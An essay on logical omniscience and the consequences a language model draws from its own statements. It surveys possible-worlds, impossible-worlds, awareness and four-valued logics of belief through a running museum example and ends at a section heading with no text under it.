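# Which Logical Consequences a Language Model Draws from Its Own Statements

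## Logical omniscience and the consequences a model actually draws

A logically omniscient reasoner accepts every logical consequence of what it accepts, including all the truths of logic. Philosophers developed the standard formal models of knowledge and belief from the 1950s onward, and economists and computer scientists later adopted them. In these models, every reasoner is logically omniscient. No human is, and neither are language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model can assert a claim in one sentence and contradict one of its obvious implications in the next. Anyone who relies on one has reason to ask how far it draws the consequences of its own statements. Answering that requires a theory of reasoners who miss consequences and a way to find out which ones a given language model misses.

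Suppose a tourist asks a model for help with the day's plans. The model writes "today is Monday" and later "if it is Monday, the museum is closed", then recommends visiting the museum today. Both statements, p ("today is Monday") and "if p then q" (where q is "the museum is closed"), may well be true. The advice is still useless because it ignores q, which follows from them.

### From possible worlds to omniscience

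A statement is a logical consequence of others if it must be true whenever they are. The statement q is a logical consequence of p and "if p then q", since no arrangement of weekdays and opening hours makes both premises true and q false. The deductive closure of a set of statements is the set of all its logical consequences, and even for the two museum statements it is infinite. It contains q. It also contains "today is Monday or the museum sells hats", "it is not the case that today is not Monday", and every truth of logic, because a statement that is true under all circumstances is true, among others, in the circumstances where the premises hold. (The logic meant here is classical logic, the kind in most textbooks.)

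The claim that believers hold all of this is an unintended consequence of an attractive definition of belief, which the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave its lasting form in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) presents it, an attitude such as knowledge or belief divides the possible worlds, the complete ways things might be, into those compatible with the attitude and those that are not. An agent believes a statement if it is true in every world compatible with the agent's beliefs.

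The museum case has four possible worlds, depending on the weekday and whether the museum is open: Monday and closed, Monday and open, another day and closed, another day and open. Believing p rules out the two worlds in which it is another day. Believing "if p then q" rules out the world in which it is Monday and the museum is open. In the one remaining world, the museum is closed. So an agent that holds these two beliefs already believes that the museum is closed, without having to infer it.

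The general argument has the same shape. Write B for the set of worlds an agent's beliefs leave open, and [s] for the set of worlds in which the statement s is true. The agent believes s exactly when B lies wholly inside [s]. Then:

1. Belief is closed under implication. If B lies inside [p] and also inside [if p then q], it lies inside their overlap. Every possible world obeys the laws of logic, so q is true throughout the overlap, and B lies inside [q]. The same reasoning covers any number of premises and any valid argument, however long.
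2. Belief is closed under equivalence. Two logically equivalent statements are true in exactly the same worlds, so there is only one set for B to lie inside. Whoever believes either statement believes the other.
3. The agent believes every logical truth. If t is true in all worlds, [t] is the set of all worlds, and B lies inside it whatever B happens to be.

*Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* uses the term "logical omniscience" for this whole class of conditions. It also follows that an agent with contradictory beliefs believes everything. If an agent believes both that the museum is closed and that it is not, no worlds are left open, so B is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set.

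Each result has counterexamples among real believers. The first fails whenever someone believes the premises but has not made the inference. For the second, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt a case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. King William III of England was in a position to know that England could avoid a war with France. This is logically equivalent to the claim that England could avoid a war with France and either could or could not avoid a nuclear war with France, because the added part is always true. But the king had no concept of nuclear war, so it would be odd to credit him with a view about it. For the third, *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, an article on limited access to information, observes that truths of arithmetic also hold in all possible worlds, so on this definition anyone who works out one simple sum thereby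 believes all of mathematics.

The gap matters outside philosophy. In *Remarks on the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Thomason (2016) points to cryptography, where security depends on how long it takes to factor the product of two large primes. The product determines the primes (8,633 can only be 89 times 97), so a logically omniscient eavesdropper would know them at once and the scheme would not be secure. Economics has the same difficulty with agents who cannot readily infer the conclusion a decision depends on. Thomason thought in 2016 that nobody was close to an adequate solution.

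Closure under implication holds in every possible-worlds model of this kind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so logicians cannot remove it by changing which worlds count as open from which. They can add or drop other principles that way, such as the disputed one that an agent who knows something must also know that she knows it. Avoiding closure requires changing either the worlds themselves or the definition of belief. One well-known proposal changes the worlds by admitting impossible ones, which are descriptions that break the laws of logic.

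Hintikka saw the problem himself. He wrote that one cannot infer that a man knows q from his knowing p, since he "may fail to see that p entails q". He proposed reinterpreting the theory so that if q follows from what someone knows, denying q is "indefensible", whether or not the person has noticed that q follows. Critics objected that this word blames the statement when the limitation lies in the person's reasoning. The reinterpretation is still useful because it makes the possible-worlds account a description of what is implicit in an agent's information. This is close to the notion of commitment, in which speakers are committed to any statement they cannot coherently deny given what they have asserted, even if they have not noticed it. The model in the museum example is committed to q, but it may not believe q in any sense that would show up in its behaviour.

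### Whether a reasoner should draw every consequence

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) argued in *Logic and Reasoning* that treating omniscience as the ideal, and every missed consequence as a small failure of reason, misunderstands what reasoning is. Reasoning is the activity of changing one's view, which includes removing beliefs as well as adding them, whereas a proof is a structure of statements. Modus ponens, the rule that leads from p and "if p then q" to q, belongs to the theory of proofs and does not determine what anyone should believe. Somebody who accepts both museum premises and then walks past the museum's open doors should give up a premise rather than conclude that the museum is closed.

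Harman's other consideration is that minds are finite. Most consequences of a person's beliefs are of no use to her, and storing as many of them as possible would take up time and room needed for other things. He develops this point in *Change in View* (1986) and concludes that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities" (quoted in Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022, *In Defense of Clutter*). Harman accepted that people believe, in a sense, that 10,001 plus 1 is 10,002, and he called such beliefs implicit. They follow obviously from explicit beliefs and take up no space of their own, so the worry about clutter applies only to explicit beliefs.

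He even denied that "avoid inconsistency" holds without exception. A person who meets a paradox may see that her beliefs conflict, find no good way to repair them, and reasonably keep them while avoiding conclusions that depend on the conflict. A sensible person also knows that she is fallible, so she believes that at least one of her beliefs is false, which guarantees that they cannot all be true.

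Logic still seems to have some bearing on belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* notes that people criticise one another for missing the obvious consequences of what they think, and this criticism seems fair. The entry describes the philosopher Hartry Field's proposal that anyone who accepts an argument as valid ought not to believe its premises while failing to believe its conclusion. A person can comply by either accepting the conclusion or dropping a premise, so the case of the open doors is no objection. Clutter is still an objection, because on a strict reading the norm faults people who have never formed a belief about Mondays and hats. A weaker norm, against believing the premises and rejecting the conclusion, avoids both objections.

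Balcerak Jackson and colleagues object to the clutter principle itself, using an example similar to the museum one. Suppose you believe that it will rain, and that if it rains your neighbour will take an umbrella to work. You have no interest in your neighbour's umbrella, but if the question crosses your mind, surely you may answer yes, since the answer follows plainly from two things you have good grounds to believe. They suggest that a rule against clutter, if there is one, governs which questions to take up and does not forbid answering a question that has already arisen. Harman himself allows in *Change in View* that a statement's being immediately implied by things one believes can be a reason to believe it.

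Nobody should fault a language model for failing to remark that "today is Monday or the museum sells hats." But the tourist's request for plans raises the question of whether the museum is open, so avoiding clutter does not excuse the model from drawing q. The model has not withdrawn either premise, so something has gone wrong on Field's view, on the weaker norm and on Harman's own view.

### Four ways of drawing a consequence

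Saying that the model "did not draw the consequence" is still ambiguous. Suppose the tourist writes back to ask whether the museum is open today, and the model answers that it is closed on Mondays. Whether the model drew the consequence depends on which of at least four meanings we intend.

A model can be committed to a consequence, accept it when asked, state it unprompted, or act on it. Commitment depends only on logic and on what the model has asserted, so a tester can work it out on paper. The other three are facts about behaviour. In the museum example, the model accepts the consequence in its reply to the tourist. It could state the consequence unprompted by adding a warning about Mondays to its first message, and act on it by suggesting another day or another museum. In practice, a model can easily do one of these without another. It might propose Tuesday without mentioning closing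 days, or give the warning and still put the museum in the afternoon's itinerary. The gap between what a model says and what it decides is large enough to need separate methods.

People show similar splits. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses an example by the philosophers Agustín Rayo and Adam Elga, in which two people try to complete an English word that ends in the letters MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. One fills in the blanks and the other gives up, although he would answer at once if asked whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in MT. Elga and Rayo conclude that a description of the information a person has must include the purposes for which the person can access it. Likewise, whether a reasoner "has" a consequence depends on the task, so a claim about whether they have it is incomplete without specifying the task.

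### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The model's weights are the numbers that determine this computation, and a large model has many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, first on an enormous quantity of text and later on examples and feedback that shape the program into an assistant. In ordinary use, talking to the model does not change its weights.

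A model's context is the text it takes in at a given moment. It usually includes instructions from the company that runs the service, the conversation so far, any documents the user has supplied, and the model's own earlier replies. A session is one conversation, and a new session starts without the text of the old one unless the service copies notes across. The model can get the museum's closing day from the context or from its weights, if training left a trace of it there. The two museum statements are in the context because the model has just written them.

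A forward pass is one run of the computation, from the context to a set of probabilities for the next fragment. It takes a fixed number of steps however hard the question is. The program builds a reply by picking a fragment, adding it to the context and running again. This picking is called sampling, and it normally involves chance, so a fragment with a probability of 70 per cent comes up about seven times in ten. The same question in the same context can therefore produce "closed" one time and "open" the next.

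Many current models work through a problem in intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text joins the context, so later forward passes can use it. A model that has just written "so the museum is closed" can proceed from that sentence as it would from one the user had typed. How much this adds to a model's ability to draw inferences depends on how much computation the problem needs, and some problems need more than a single forward pass can perform.

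This report uses the word "accept" because none of this settles whether a language model has beliefs in the sense that people do. A model accepts a statement on a given occasion if its response affirms the statement or, in a test of action, if it makes the choice that would be required if the statement were true.

### Effective inference closure

Thomason endorses formulating the omniscience problem as the question "What can be readily inferred from a given evidential basis?" For a language model, this can be measured once we fix an elicitation protocol, which specifies exactly how a response is obtained. The protocol covers the wording of the question, the rest of the context, the sampling settings, and the amount of reasoning the model may write before it answers. Let A be a set of statements the model has accepted, by asserting them or assenting to them. Fix a protocol E and an acceptance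 threshold θ between 0 and 1. The effective inference closure of A under E and θ is the set of statements s such that, with A in place, the model accepts s in at least a share θ of the responses sampled under E.

We need a threshold because the model's answers are sampled and can vary between runs. Suppose we ask the tourist's second question in a hundred fresh copies of the same conversation, and the model answers "closed" in 84 of them. Then q is in the closure at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. Neither threshold is the correct one, so a report that the model "infers q" is incomplete unless it states the threshold.

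A threshold can admit two premises and exclude their conjunction, a side effect that is easy to misread. In the same imaginary test, the model might affirm p in 92 responses out of a hundred, the closing rule in 91, and their conjunction in 85. At a threshold of 0.9, only the two premises are in the set, though no single response need contain a contradiction. Harman similarly observes that a conjunction of two uncertain and at least slightly independent beliefs is less probable than either, so accepting what follows from one's beliefs can lead to accepting something improbable. A share of responses is not a degree of belief, but it too can be lower for a conjunction than for either premise.

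A statement can also be in the set without the model having inferred it from A. Museums often close on Mondays, so a model may answer "closed" from what it learned in training, even without the premises. To check for this, one can ask the same question without A and compare the answers. A rise in the share of "closed" answers from 30 per cent without A to 84 per cent with it would show that the premises made a difference. If the share is 84 per cent both times, the test has measured general knowledge about museums.

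### Why "closure" is a loose word here

Around 1930 the Polish logician Alfred Tarski set out conditions that an operation should meet to count as consequence in the strict, logical sense. The operation takes a set of statements A and yields a set C(A). First, C(A) includes A. Second, adding statements to A never removes anything from C(A). Third, applying the operation again adds nothing, so C(C(A)) = C(A). Deductive closure satisfies all three conditions, but the effective inference closure of a language model need not satisfy any of them.

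A model can fail the first condition by losing a premise, so that a statement in A is missing from C(A). For example, suppose the model writes "today is Monday" and the conversation then turns to restaurants for several pages. When the tourist asks what day it is, the model replies that it has no access to the date.

A model violates the second condition if new information makes it drop an earlier conclusion. Suppose a model given the two museum statements outputs "The museum is closed", but outputs "The museum is open" once we add that the museum's café is lovely on a quiet morning. This is clearly an error, because the remark about the café is irrelevant. But suppose we instead add that today is a public holiday and that the museum opens on all public holidays. In classical logic, q still follows from the original premises, and its negation now follows from the enlarged set. A sensible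 reader would decide that the closing rule has an exception and withdraw it. A model that does the same violates Tarski's second condition, but its revision is reasonable. This is Harman's point about dropping a premise, and it means that a tester who counts every lost conclusion as a mistake will penalize some good reasoning.

To test the third condition, we can add a rule to the two museum statements: if the museum is closed, its cloakroom is closed. Asked about the museum, the model answers that it is closed, but asked about the cloakroom in a fresh copy of the conversation, with no room to reason first, it answers that the cloakroom is open. If we then add "the museum is closed" to the context as another statement and ask about the cloakroom again, the model answers correctly. The second application of the operation has produced something the first did not. A person may also find each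 of two steps obvious and still not see what follows from the two together, a possibility that *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* adopts from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Weng Hong Tang.

These failures make a model's inferences harder to map. Where Tarski's conditions hold, a tester who knows that q is in C(A) and that r is in C({q}) can conclude that r is in C(A) without testing it. With a language model, the tester has to check r separately.

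## Impossible worlds as a model of limited reasoners

Let p be "today is Monday" and q be "the museum is closed". The proof that belief is closed under implication assumes that q is true in every world where p and "if p then q" are both true. Hintikka dropped this assumption in 1975 and admitted impossible worlds. His reason, which Bjerring quotes in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, was that such worlds "look possible and hence must be admissible as epistemic alternatives". Someone who accepts both premises but has not combined them has not yet ruled out that the museum is open today. A description of what she has not ruled out should therefore include a world where both premises are true and q is not.

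The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) describes a version of the idea that the logician Veikko Rantala developed in 1982. At Rantala's impossible worlds, the truth value of every sentence is independent of the truth values of its parts, so "Today is Monday and the museum is closed" can be true while "the museum is closed" is not. An agent still believes whatever is true in all the worlds she leaves open, but some of those worlds may now be impossible. This changes only the account of belief. Logical consequence still depends on the possible worlds alone, so q still follows from the two premises, and anyone who asserts them is still committed to it.

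### The museum with two impossible worlds

The computer scientists Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, state the approach as a structure with four components, (W, W′, π, C):

- W is a set of possible worlds, with at least one member.
- W′ is the set of worlds the agent considers possible. It may have members outside W, and those are the impossible worlds.
- π fixes which atomic sentences are true at each world in W. The usual rules for "not", "and" and "if" then settle the compound sentences.
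- C gives each impossible world a list of sentences. A sentence is true at an impossible world if it is on the list, and for no other reason.

The agent knows a sentence if it is true at every world in W′. Since W′ does not have to include the actual world, what the agent "knows" may be false, and the definition works equally well for belief.

Only one of the four possible worlds in the museum example, which we call a, is compatible with both premises. We can add two impossible worlds: g, where q is neither true nor false, and d, where q is false.

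| World | Kind | p | if p then q | q | not q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | possible | true | true | true | false |
| g | impossible | on the list | on the list | missing | missing |
| d | impossible | on the list | on the list | missing | on the list |

If W′ contains only a, the agent believes q and is again logically omniscient. If W′ contains a and g, she believes p and the rule, because both are true at both worlds. She believes nothing else, because g's list contains only those two premises. She therefore does not believe q, "not q", the conjunction of the premises, or "today is Monday or the museum sells hats". If W′ contains only d, she believes both premises and that the museum is not closed.

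A language model that never considers the opening hours resembles the agent with a and g, while one that answers "yes, it's open today" resembles the agent with d.

### Lists, awareness and algorithms

Halpern and Pucella compare impossible worlds with three other ways of avoiding omniscience. The simplest is the syntactic approach, which gives the agent a list of sentences and treats her as believing whatever is on it. In the museum example, the list would be p and the rule.

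The awareness approach keeps the possible worlds, but an agent believes a sentence only if it is true in every world she considers possible and she is aware of it. In the museum case, W′ contains only a, where q is true, but the agent is not aware of q and so does not believe it. This approach suits people who lack a concept, as William III lacked the concept of nuclear war. Economists generally use awareness this way. They suppose that an agent is unaware of certain basic sentences, and therefore of every compound sentence that contains one of them.

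In algorithmic knowledge, an agent has a procedure that takes a sentence and returns "yes", "no" or "?", and the agent believes the sentences for which the procedure returns "yes". A procedure that only searched the tourist's conversation for an exact match would return "yes" for p and for the rule, and "?" for q. Halpern and Pucella illustrate the approach with an eavesdropper on encrypted messages, who can split messages into their parts and decrypt any whose key she holds, but cannot break a cipher. Her procedure searches for a way to extract a given message using these two operations, and if it finds one, she knows she has the message.

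### Where the four approaches differ

In one setting the four approaches can represent exactly the same reasoners. For any finite set F of sentences and any consistent set G of facts, each approach has a structure in which the facts in G hold and the agent believes exactly the sentences in F. Halpern and Pucella credit this result to earlier authors and review the proof. The list and the algorithm can reproduce F directly. The impossible-worlds structure needs one open world whose list is F. The awareness structure leaves no worlds open, so every sentence is trivially true in all open worlds and the filter alone determines what the agent believes. F may be empty or contradictory, so these structures impose no laws on belief beyond those of ordinary propositional logic.

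The result depends on allowing the agent to rule out every possible world. If she must leave at least one open, everything she believes is true at that world, so she cannot believe "not q" along with both premises. An awareness structure can then represent a reasoner who never infers q, but not one who denies q. An impossible-worlds structure can represent the denial if W′ is allowed to consist entirely of impossible worlds, as it does when its one member is d.

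Adding probability makes the difference larger, because probabilities require at least one open world. Each open world has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the open worlds where it is true. In the awareness structure, all the weight is on a, so q has probability 1 even though the agent is unaware of q and does not believe it. The awareness filter changes her beliefs but leaves her probabilities logically perfect.

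If a has a weight of 0.6 and g has 0.4, both premises have probability 1, q has 0.6 and "not q" has 0, so the probabilities of q and its negation add up to 0.6. If we move the 0.4 from g to d, "not q" rises to 0.4 and the sum is 1, but the agent is still certain of two premises and only 60 per cent confident of what follows from them. Halpern and Pucella prove that in the most permissive of these structures, the only remaining constraint on the probability of a sentence is that it lies between 0 and 1. They consider the awareness result correct if the numbers are objective chances, which are equal for equivalent sentences. If the numbers are the agent's own estimates, impossible worlds do better. Lists and algorithms are not part of this comparison because they determine belief without using worlds.

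### Which impossible worlds to include

The modeler is free to choose the worlds, but choosing them can be hard. Halpern and Pucella give the example of Alice, who does not know whether some large number n is prime. She considers a world where n is prime and a world where it is composite, one of which must be impossible. Suppose n is composite, so that it is the product of two smaller numbers. If Alice understands multiplication, it is hard to say what she is imagining when she imagines that no such numbers exist.

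They answer that people describe a set of worlds by some condition, without working out each world in that much detail. If Alice cares about k numbers, her description produces 2^k worlds, one for each way of labelling the numbers prime or composite, and only one of these is possible. A test then removes the worlds that are clearly impossible. An easy test can establish that 3 is prime, but not that 2^24,036,583 − 1 is. As Alice does more computation, the test becomes stricter and fewer worlds remain.

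This recipe suits questions about a short list of numbers. But it gives no general rule for which inferences a reasoner should be able to make, and without one any choice of worlds is allowed. Any ten sentences, picked at random, form the list of some impossible world. Bjerring accepts that the full collection of such worlds can represent extremely poor reasoners, who may miss any inference, however simple, but points out that it lacks the structure to represent better ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the related complaint that worlds without logical structure are no real improvement on a list of believed sentences. The museum example illustrates this, since we left q off the list for g and then derived that the agent does not believe q.

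### Bjerring's impossibility result

Most people draw some of the logical consequences of what they know and miss others. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in a letter that he found himself reasoning about "subtly impossible situations" while rejecting blatant ones, and that he did not understand the distinction. Bjerring tries to make the distinction precise. His "moderately ideal" agent knows the ordinary rules of inference and never misses what she can infer from her knowledge by applying one rule once, but she may miss anything that takes more steps. A set of sentences is blatantly inconsistent if a contradiction follows from at most one application of a rule, and subtly inconsistent if a contradiction follows only after more.

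The list {p, if p then q, not q} is blatantly inconsistent, because one use of modus ponens gives q. If the cloakroom rule is written as "if q then r", where r is "the cloakroom is closed", then the list {p, if p then q, if q then r, not r} is subtly inconsistent, because deriving r takes two steps. A moderately ideal agent should rule out every world where the first list is true, but may leave open a world where the second is.

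Bjerring proves that no collection of worlds meets all three of these conditions:

1. **It contains impossible worlds.** Without them, the agent is omniscient.
2. **It contains no partial worlds.** For every sentence A, each world includes either A or "not A". Standard possible worlds are complete in this sense, and keeping the condition avoids having to explain what it means for a sentence to have no truth value at a world.
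3. **It contains no blatantly impossible worlds.** If it did, nothing in the collection would guarantee that the agent rejects obvious contradictions.

The cloakroom example shows why. A complete world containing the four sentences on the subtle list must also contain either q or "not q". If it contains "not q", it has p, the first rule and "not q" together. If it contains q, it has q, the second rule and "not r" together. Both combinations are blatantly inconsistent, so the contradiction is subtle only in a world that contains neither q nor "not q".

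The general proof works the same way. Suppose the list for a complete world contained exactly one sentence from each pair A and "not A", and contained "if A then B" exactly when it lacked A or contained B. We could then make the whole list true by declaring its atomic sentences true and all other atomic sentences false. An inconsistent list must therefore break one of these two requirements. If it breaks the requirement on pairs, completeness ensures that it contains some A together with "not A", which is already a contradiction. If it breaks the requirement on conditionals, there are two possibilities:

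- The list contains "if A then B" and A but lacks B. Since it is complete, it contains "not B", and one use of modus ponens gives a contradiction.
- The list lacks "if A then B" although it also lacks A or contains B. By completeness it contains the negation of the conditional, together with "not A" or B. A conditional is false only if A is true and B is false, so one step from its negation gives A and "not B", which contradicts the other sentence.

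Bjerring defines the remaining connectives in terms of "not" and "if", so these cases cover all of propositional logic. Every complete impossible world is therefore blatantly impossible.

The definition of "blatant" is open to objection because it depends on a particular set of rules and a limit of one step. Bjerring replies that the basic contradictions in the proof take only a few steps in most normal systems, and that any minimally rational agent can rule them out. That seems right for people but is less certain for language models, whose ability to make these inferences has to be measured.

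Bjerring would most readily give up the completeness condition. World g is partial, since it does not settle q, and its list contains no contradiction. But a competent agent should rule out g, because she can see at once that q follows from its list. Suppose we require every world to contain whatever follows from its list in one step. Then g must include q. If the cloakroom rule is also on the list, g must include r, and then whatever follows from r. The ordinary rules of inference together yield every logical consequence, so the requirement makes every world deductively closed and the agent omniscient again.

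### Jago's answer: the missed step is indeterminate

In *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, Mark Jago (2013) treats this as a paradox about reasoners, whatever formal model we use. A rational person seems to know the trivial consequences of what she knows. But she does not know all the consequences, even though a chain of trivial steps leads to each one. So somewhere along the chain to a consequence she doesn't know, she must miss a trivial one.

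Jago compares this with older puzzles about vague words. Guests at a party take sweets from a box. Taking 3 is not greedy and taking 1,000 is, so greed begins at some number in between, but nobody can say which. In the same way, a person's knowledge ends at some step, but nobody can say which. Jago claims that people do miss trivial consequences, but that it is never determinate that they miss a particular one. If q follows trivially from what someone determinately knows, then either she knows q or there is no determinate fact about whether she does.

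His formal model gives every world a list of truths and a list of falsehoods, and a sentence may be on neither. A world's rank is the number of lines in the smallest branching proof that its lists cannot both be right. A world where p and the museum rule are true and q is false has rank 3, and one where p and both rules are true and r is false has rank 5. Consistent worlds have infinite rank, even if some sentences are on neither list. A rational agent can leave open only worlds of sufficiently high rank, and the cut-off is vague in the way that the height at which a person becomes tall is vague. If the cut-off is 5, the agent excludes the museum contradiction but may leave open the one about the cloakroom.

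World g has infinite rank, so it stays. Jago deals with it by giving the agent several alternative sets of open worlds. If no open world counts a sentence as false, one of the alternatives drops the impossible worlds where the sentence is not true. Applied to the set containing a and g, this leaves only a. The agent fails to know q on the original set but knows it on the alternative. Only what holds on all the alternatives is determinate, so it is indeterminate whether she knows q. Jago proves in general that nobody determinately fails to know a trivial consequence of what she determinately knows.

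Jago can reject Bjerring's pessimism because Jago's worlds may be partial and his standard of triviality is vague. It is less clear how much the theorem explains. Jago wants to avoid simply stipulating the desired principle in the model, but the alternatives come close to doing that, since each fills a gap that must be filled for the principle to hold. In *Simple Semantics for Logics of Indeterminate Epistemic Closure*, Caret keeps Jago's principles but finds his official semantics hard to navigate and partly dependent on substantive metaphysics, and offers a simpler one that is meant to be neutral.

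The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises a doubt about rank itself, noting that the length of a proof may not match how obvious its conclusion is. Extracting the last statement from a conjunction of fifty, built up by nesting one "and" inside another, takes dozens of steps, though anyone can read it off the page. Inferring "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B" needs a proof of size 5, but people do get it wrong. Jago anticipates this objection and replies that his notion is normative and makes no claim about psychology. But a tester who wants to predict mistakes needs the psychological notion, or its equivalent for language models.

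The claim of indeterminacy is hard to apply to language models for another reason. Suppose a language model affirms both museum statements in all of a hundred runs and answers "open" in 97 of them. It would be odd to call it indeterminate whether the model accepts q. Jago's own test for implicit belief, which he calls good but fallible, is whether a sincere and attentive agent would assent if asked, and this model usually dissents. His theory concerns rational agents, so the natural conclusion is that the model is not rational in this respect and that the theory does not cover which inferences it makes.

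### Stalnaker's case for possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker, who devised the William III example, would model belief with possible worlds alone. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) sets out his reasons before arguing against him. On Stalnaker's view, we identify beliefs by the information they carry about the believer's surroundings and by the behaviour they help explain. Believing that the museum is closed means being in a state that people are in, under optimal conditions, only if the museum is closed, and that leads those who want to see the paintings to stay away. Sentences play no part in this account. If p and the rule are true of the surroundings, so is q, so a state that carries the information in both premises also carries the information in q. On this view, closure follows from what belief is, and there is nothing for impossible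 worlds to represent, because the surroundings are never in an impossible condition.

Stalnaker explains apparent failures to draw logical consequences in two ways. First, a person who seems not to know a theorem is ignorant about language, because they do not know that a certain string of symbols expresses a necessary truth. Second, a person may have several separate belief states, each logically perfect, that guide different kinds of action. A language model might have one belief state that guides its remarks about the calendar and another that guides the itineraries it writes.

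Behaviour also provides an objection to Stalnaker's account. Bjerring and Tang describe Hartry Field's comparison of two beliefs, that one can trisect a 60-degree angle and that a certain map needs more than four colours. Neither can be true, so on Stalnaker's account they have the same content, the empty set of worlds. But people act on them differently, using a compass for the first and coloured pencils for the second. Field doubts that ignorance about sentences or divided belief can plausibly explain this difference.

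In their own objection, Bjerring and Tang grant Stalnaker both of his explanations. Suppose that a person understands a few premises, knows them to be true, and knows the relevant rules of inference, all within a single belief state. That state is deductively closed, so she also knows every conclusion that the rules yield from those premises, including ones that would take a logician all day to derive. To avoid this, Stalnaker would have to divide the mind so finely that no single belief state contains even a few premises and the rules. But then a person could miss any inference, however simple, which is also the problem with unrestricted impossible worlds.

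A defender might answer that people can know a rule in general and fail to recognise an instance of it. Bjerring and Tang reply that someone who understands both "it rains" and "if it rains, the game will be cancelled" doesn't need to recognise anything more. The defender's answer is stronger for a language model, because a model that can recite modus ponens may still fail to apply it to the museum example, and we cannot assume that it understands the sentences in the sense Bjerring and Tang require.

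### What each choice predicts about a language model's answers

Suppose we put p, the museum rule and the cloakroom rule in a language model's context, then ask in separate sessions whether the museum is closed and whether the cloakroom is closed, allowing the answers "yes", "no" and "can't tell". If the model is an undivided agent with only possible worlds open, and it has not withdrawn a premise, it will answer "yes" to both questions, however we word them and however many further rules we add. A single failure that recurs reliably refutes this account for the elicitation protocol we used.

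Unrestricted impossible worlds allow all nine pairs of answers. They can record the answers the model gave, but they can predict answers only if the worlds are chosen on some other basis. A theorist can require the worlds to obey a weaker logic, or derive them from the agent's preferences, as the economist Barton Lipman does. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, instead let beliefs change as the agent makes inferences.

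Models of awareness predict that asking a language model about a consequence it missed will often be enough for it to draw that consequence. A language model that plans a museum visit without considering opening hours should answer correctly once the tourist mentions them. If it still wrongly says that the museum is open, lack of awareness was not the problem. Models of algorithmic knowledge fit a language model almost by definition, since under a fixed protocol the program is the procedure that returns the answers. For the same reason, they predict nothing new without a simpler description of what the program does.

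Jago's ranked worlds, with the cut-off at 5, make a more specific prediction. The model may say "yes" or "can't tell" about the museum, but it should never say "no", because every world where the premises are true and the museum is open has too low a rank. About the cloakroom it may give any of the three answers. To check this, a tester has to record "can't tell" and "no" separately, because a test that only counts correct answers would mark both as failures.

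## Nonclassical logics and divided belief states

Suppose the tourist opens two sessions with the same language model on the same morning. In one, the model writes p, "today is Monday", and in the other it writes "not p", that today is not Monday. In classical logic, every statement follows from this pair, a result logicians call explosion. Let r be any statement, such as "the museum sells hats". Since p is true, "p or r" is true. But "not p" rules out p, so r must be true.

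The model will not go on to accept every statement, and it may plan a sensible day in either session. Classical logic shows that the model's two statements cannot both be true, but it does not help describe what the model accepts next. A logic that blocks explosion is called paraconsistent. Some paraconsistent logics weaken the rules for "or", while others prevent a reasoner from combining the two statements. A third approach keeps classical logic and divides the reasoner's beliefs into separate states.

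### Four values instead of two

The American logicians Nuel Belnap and J. Michael Dunn developed the four-valued logic of first-degree entailment in the 1960s and 1970s. Belnap imagined a computer that answers questions using information from several people, who may contradict one another. For each statement, the computer records whether anyone supports it and whether anyone opposes it. A statement with support alone has the value "true", and one with opposition alone has the value "false". The other two values are "both" and "neither". Compound statements get their values from their parts:

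- "Not A" has support if A has opposition, and opposition if A has support.
- "A and B" has support if both parts do, and opposition if at least one part does.
- "A or B" has support if at least one part does, and opposition if both parts do.

A conclusion follows if it has support under every assignment of values that gives all the premises support. To show that q, "the museum is closed", does not follow from p, "not p" and "not p or q", we need only one assignment in which the premises have support and q does not:

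| Statement | Support | Opposition | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes | yes | both |
| not p | yes | yes | both |
| not p or q | yes | yes | both |
| q | no | yes | false |

The third premise gets its support from "not p" alone, so it provides no reason to accept q.

These rules have some odd results. If the two sessions disagree about Monday and neither mentions hats, "today is Monday and the museum sells hats" is simply false, because the first part has opposition and the second has no support. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026), which verifies the algebra of the four values with the proof checker Lean, calls this a pessimistic resolution.

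More seriously, the museum inference fails even for a model that never contradicts itself. Classical logic treats "if p then q" as equivalent to "not p or q", but the table shows that q does not follow from "not p or q" and p. It follows only that either q is true or both p and "not p" are. A reasoner could infer q whenever there is no sign of a conflict about p, but that policy would be an addition to the logic.

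### Levesque's explicit and implicit belief

Hector Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) uses this logic to model belief. It replaces possible worlds with situations, in which a statement can be both true and false, or neither. An agent explicitly believes whatever is true in all the situations her beliefs leave open. She implicitly believes whatever is true in all the possible worlds compatible with those situations. An agent who explicitly believes p and the museum rule therefore believes q implicitly, but may not believe it explicitly.

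Implicit belief is close to commitment and has the same difficulty with contradictions. If the agent explicitly believes both p and "not p", no possible world is compatible with her situations, so she implicitly believes everything. Levesque's logic prevents the contradiction from making her explicitly believe everything, but she is still committed to everything.

Explicit belief does not include every truth of logic. A situation that leaves open whether the museum sells hats does not support "the museum sells hats or it does not". An agent can therefore learn something from a tautology, a statement that is true by its logical form alone. Suppose an agent explicitly believes only that today is Monday. She need not believe "either today is Monday and the museum sells hats, or today is Monday and it does not". If we tell her that the museum sells hats or does not, we give her no information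 about the museum, but she rules out the situations that leave the question open and comes to believe the longer statement.

Mentioning hats can also change a language model's answer, which may make this seem less strange for a model, but the reason is different. Levesque's agent learns from the tautology because the tautology excludes situations, while the model's answer changes because the mention adds words to its context. An irrelevant question about hats could have the same effect on the model without excluding any situations.

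### Accepting statements without their conjunction

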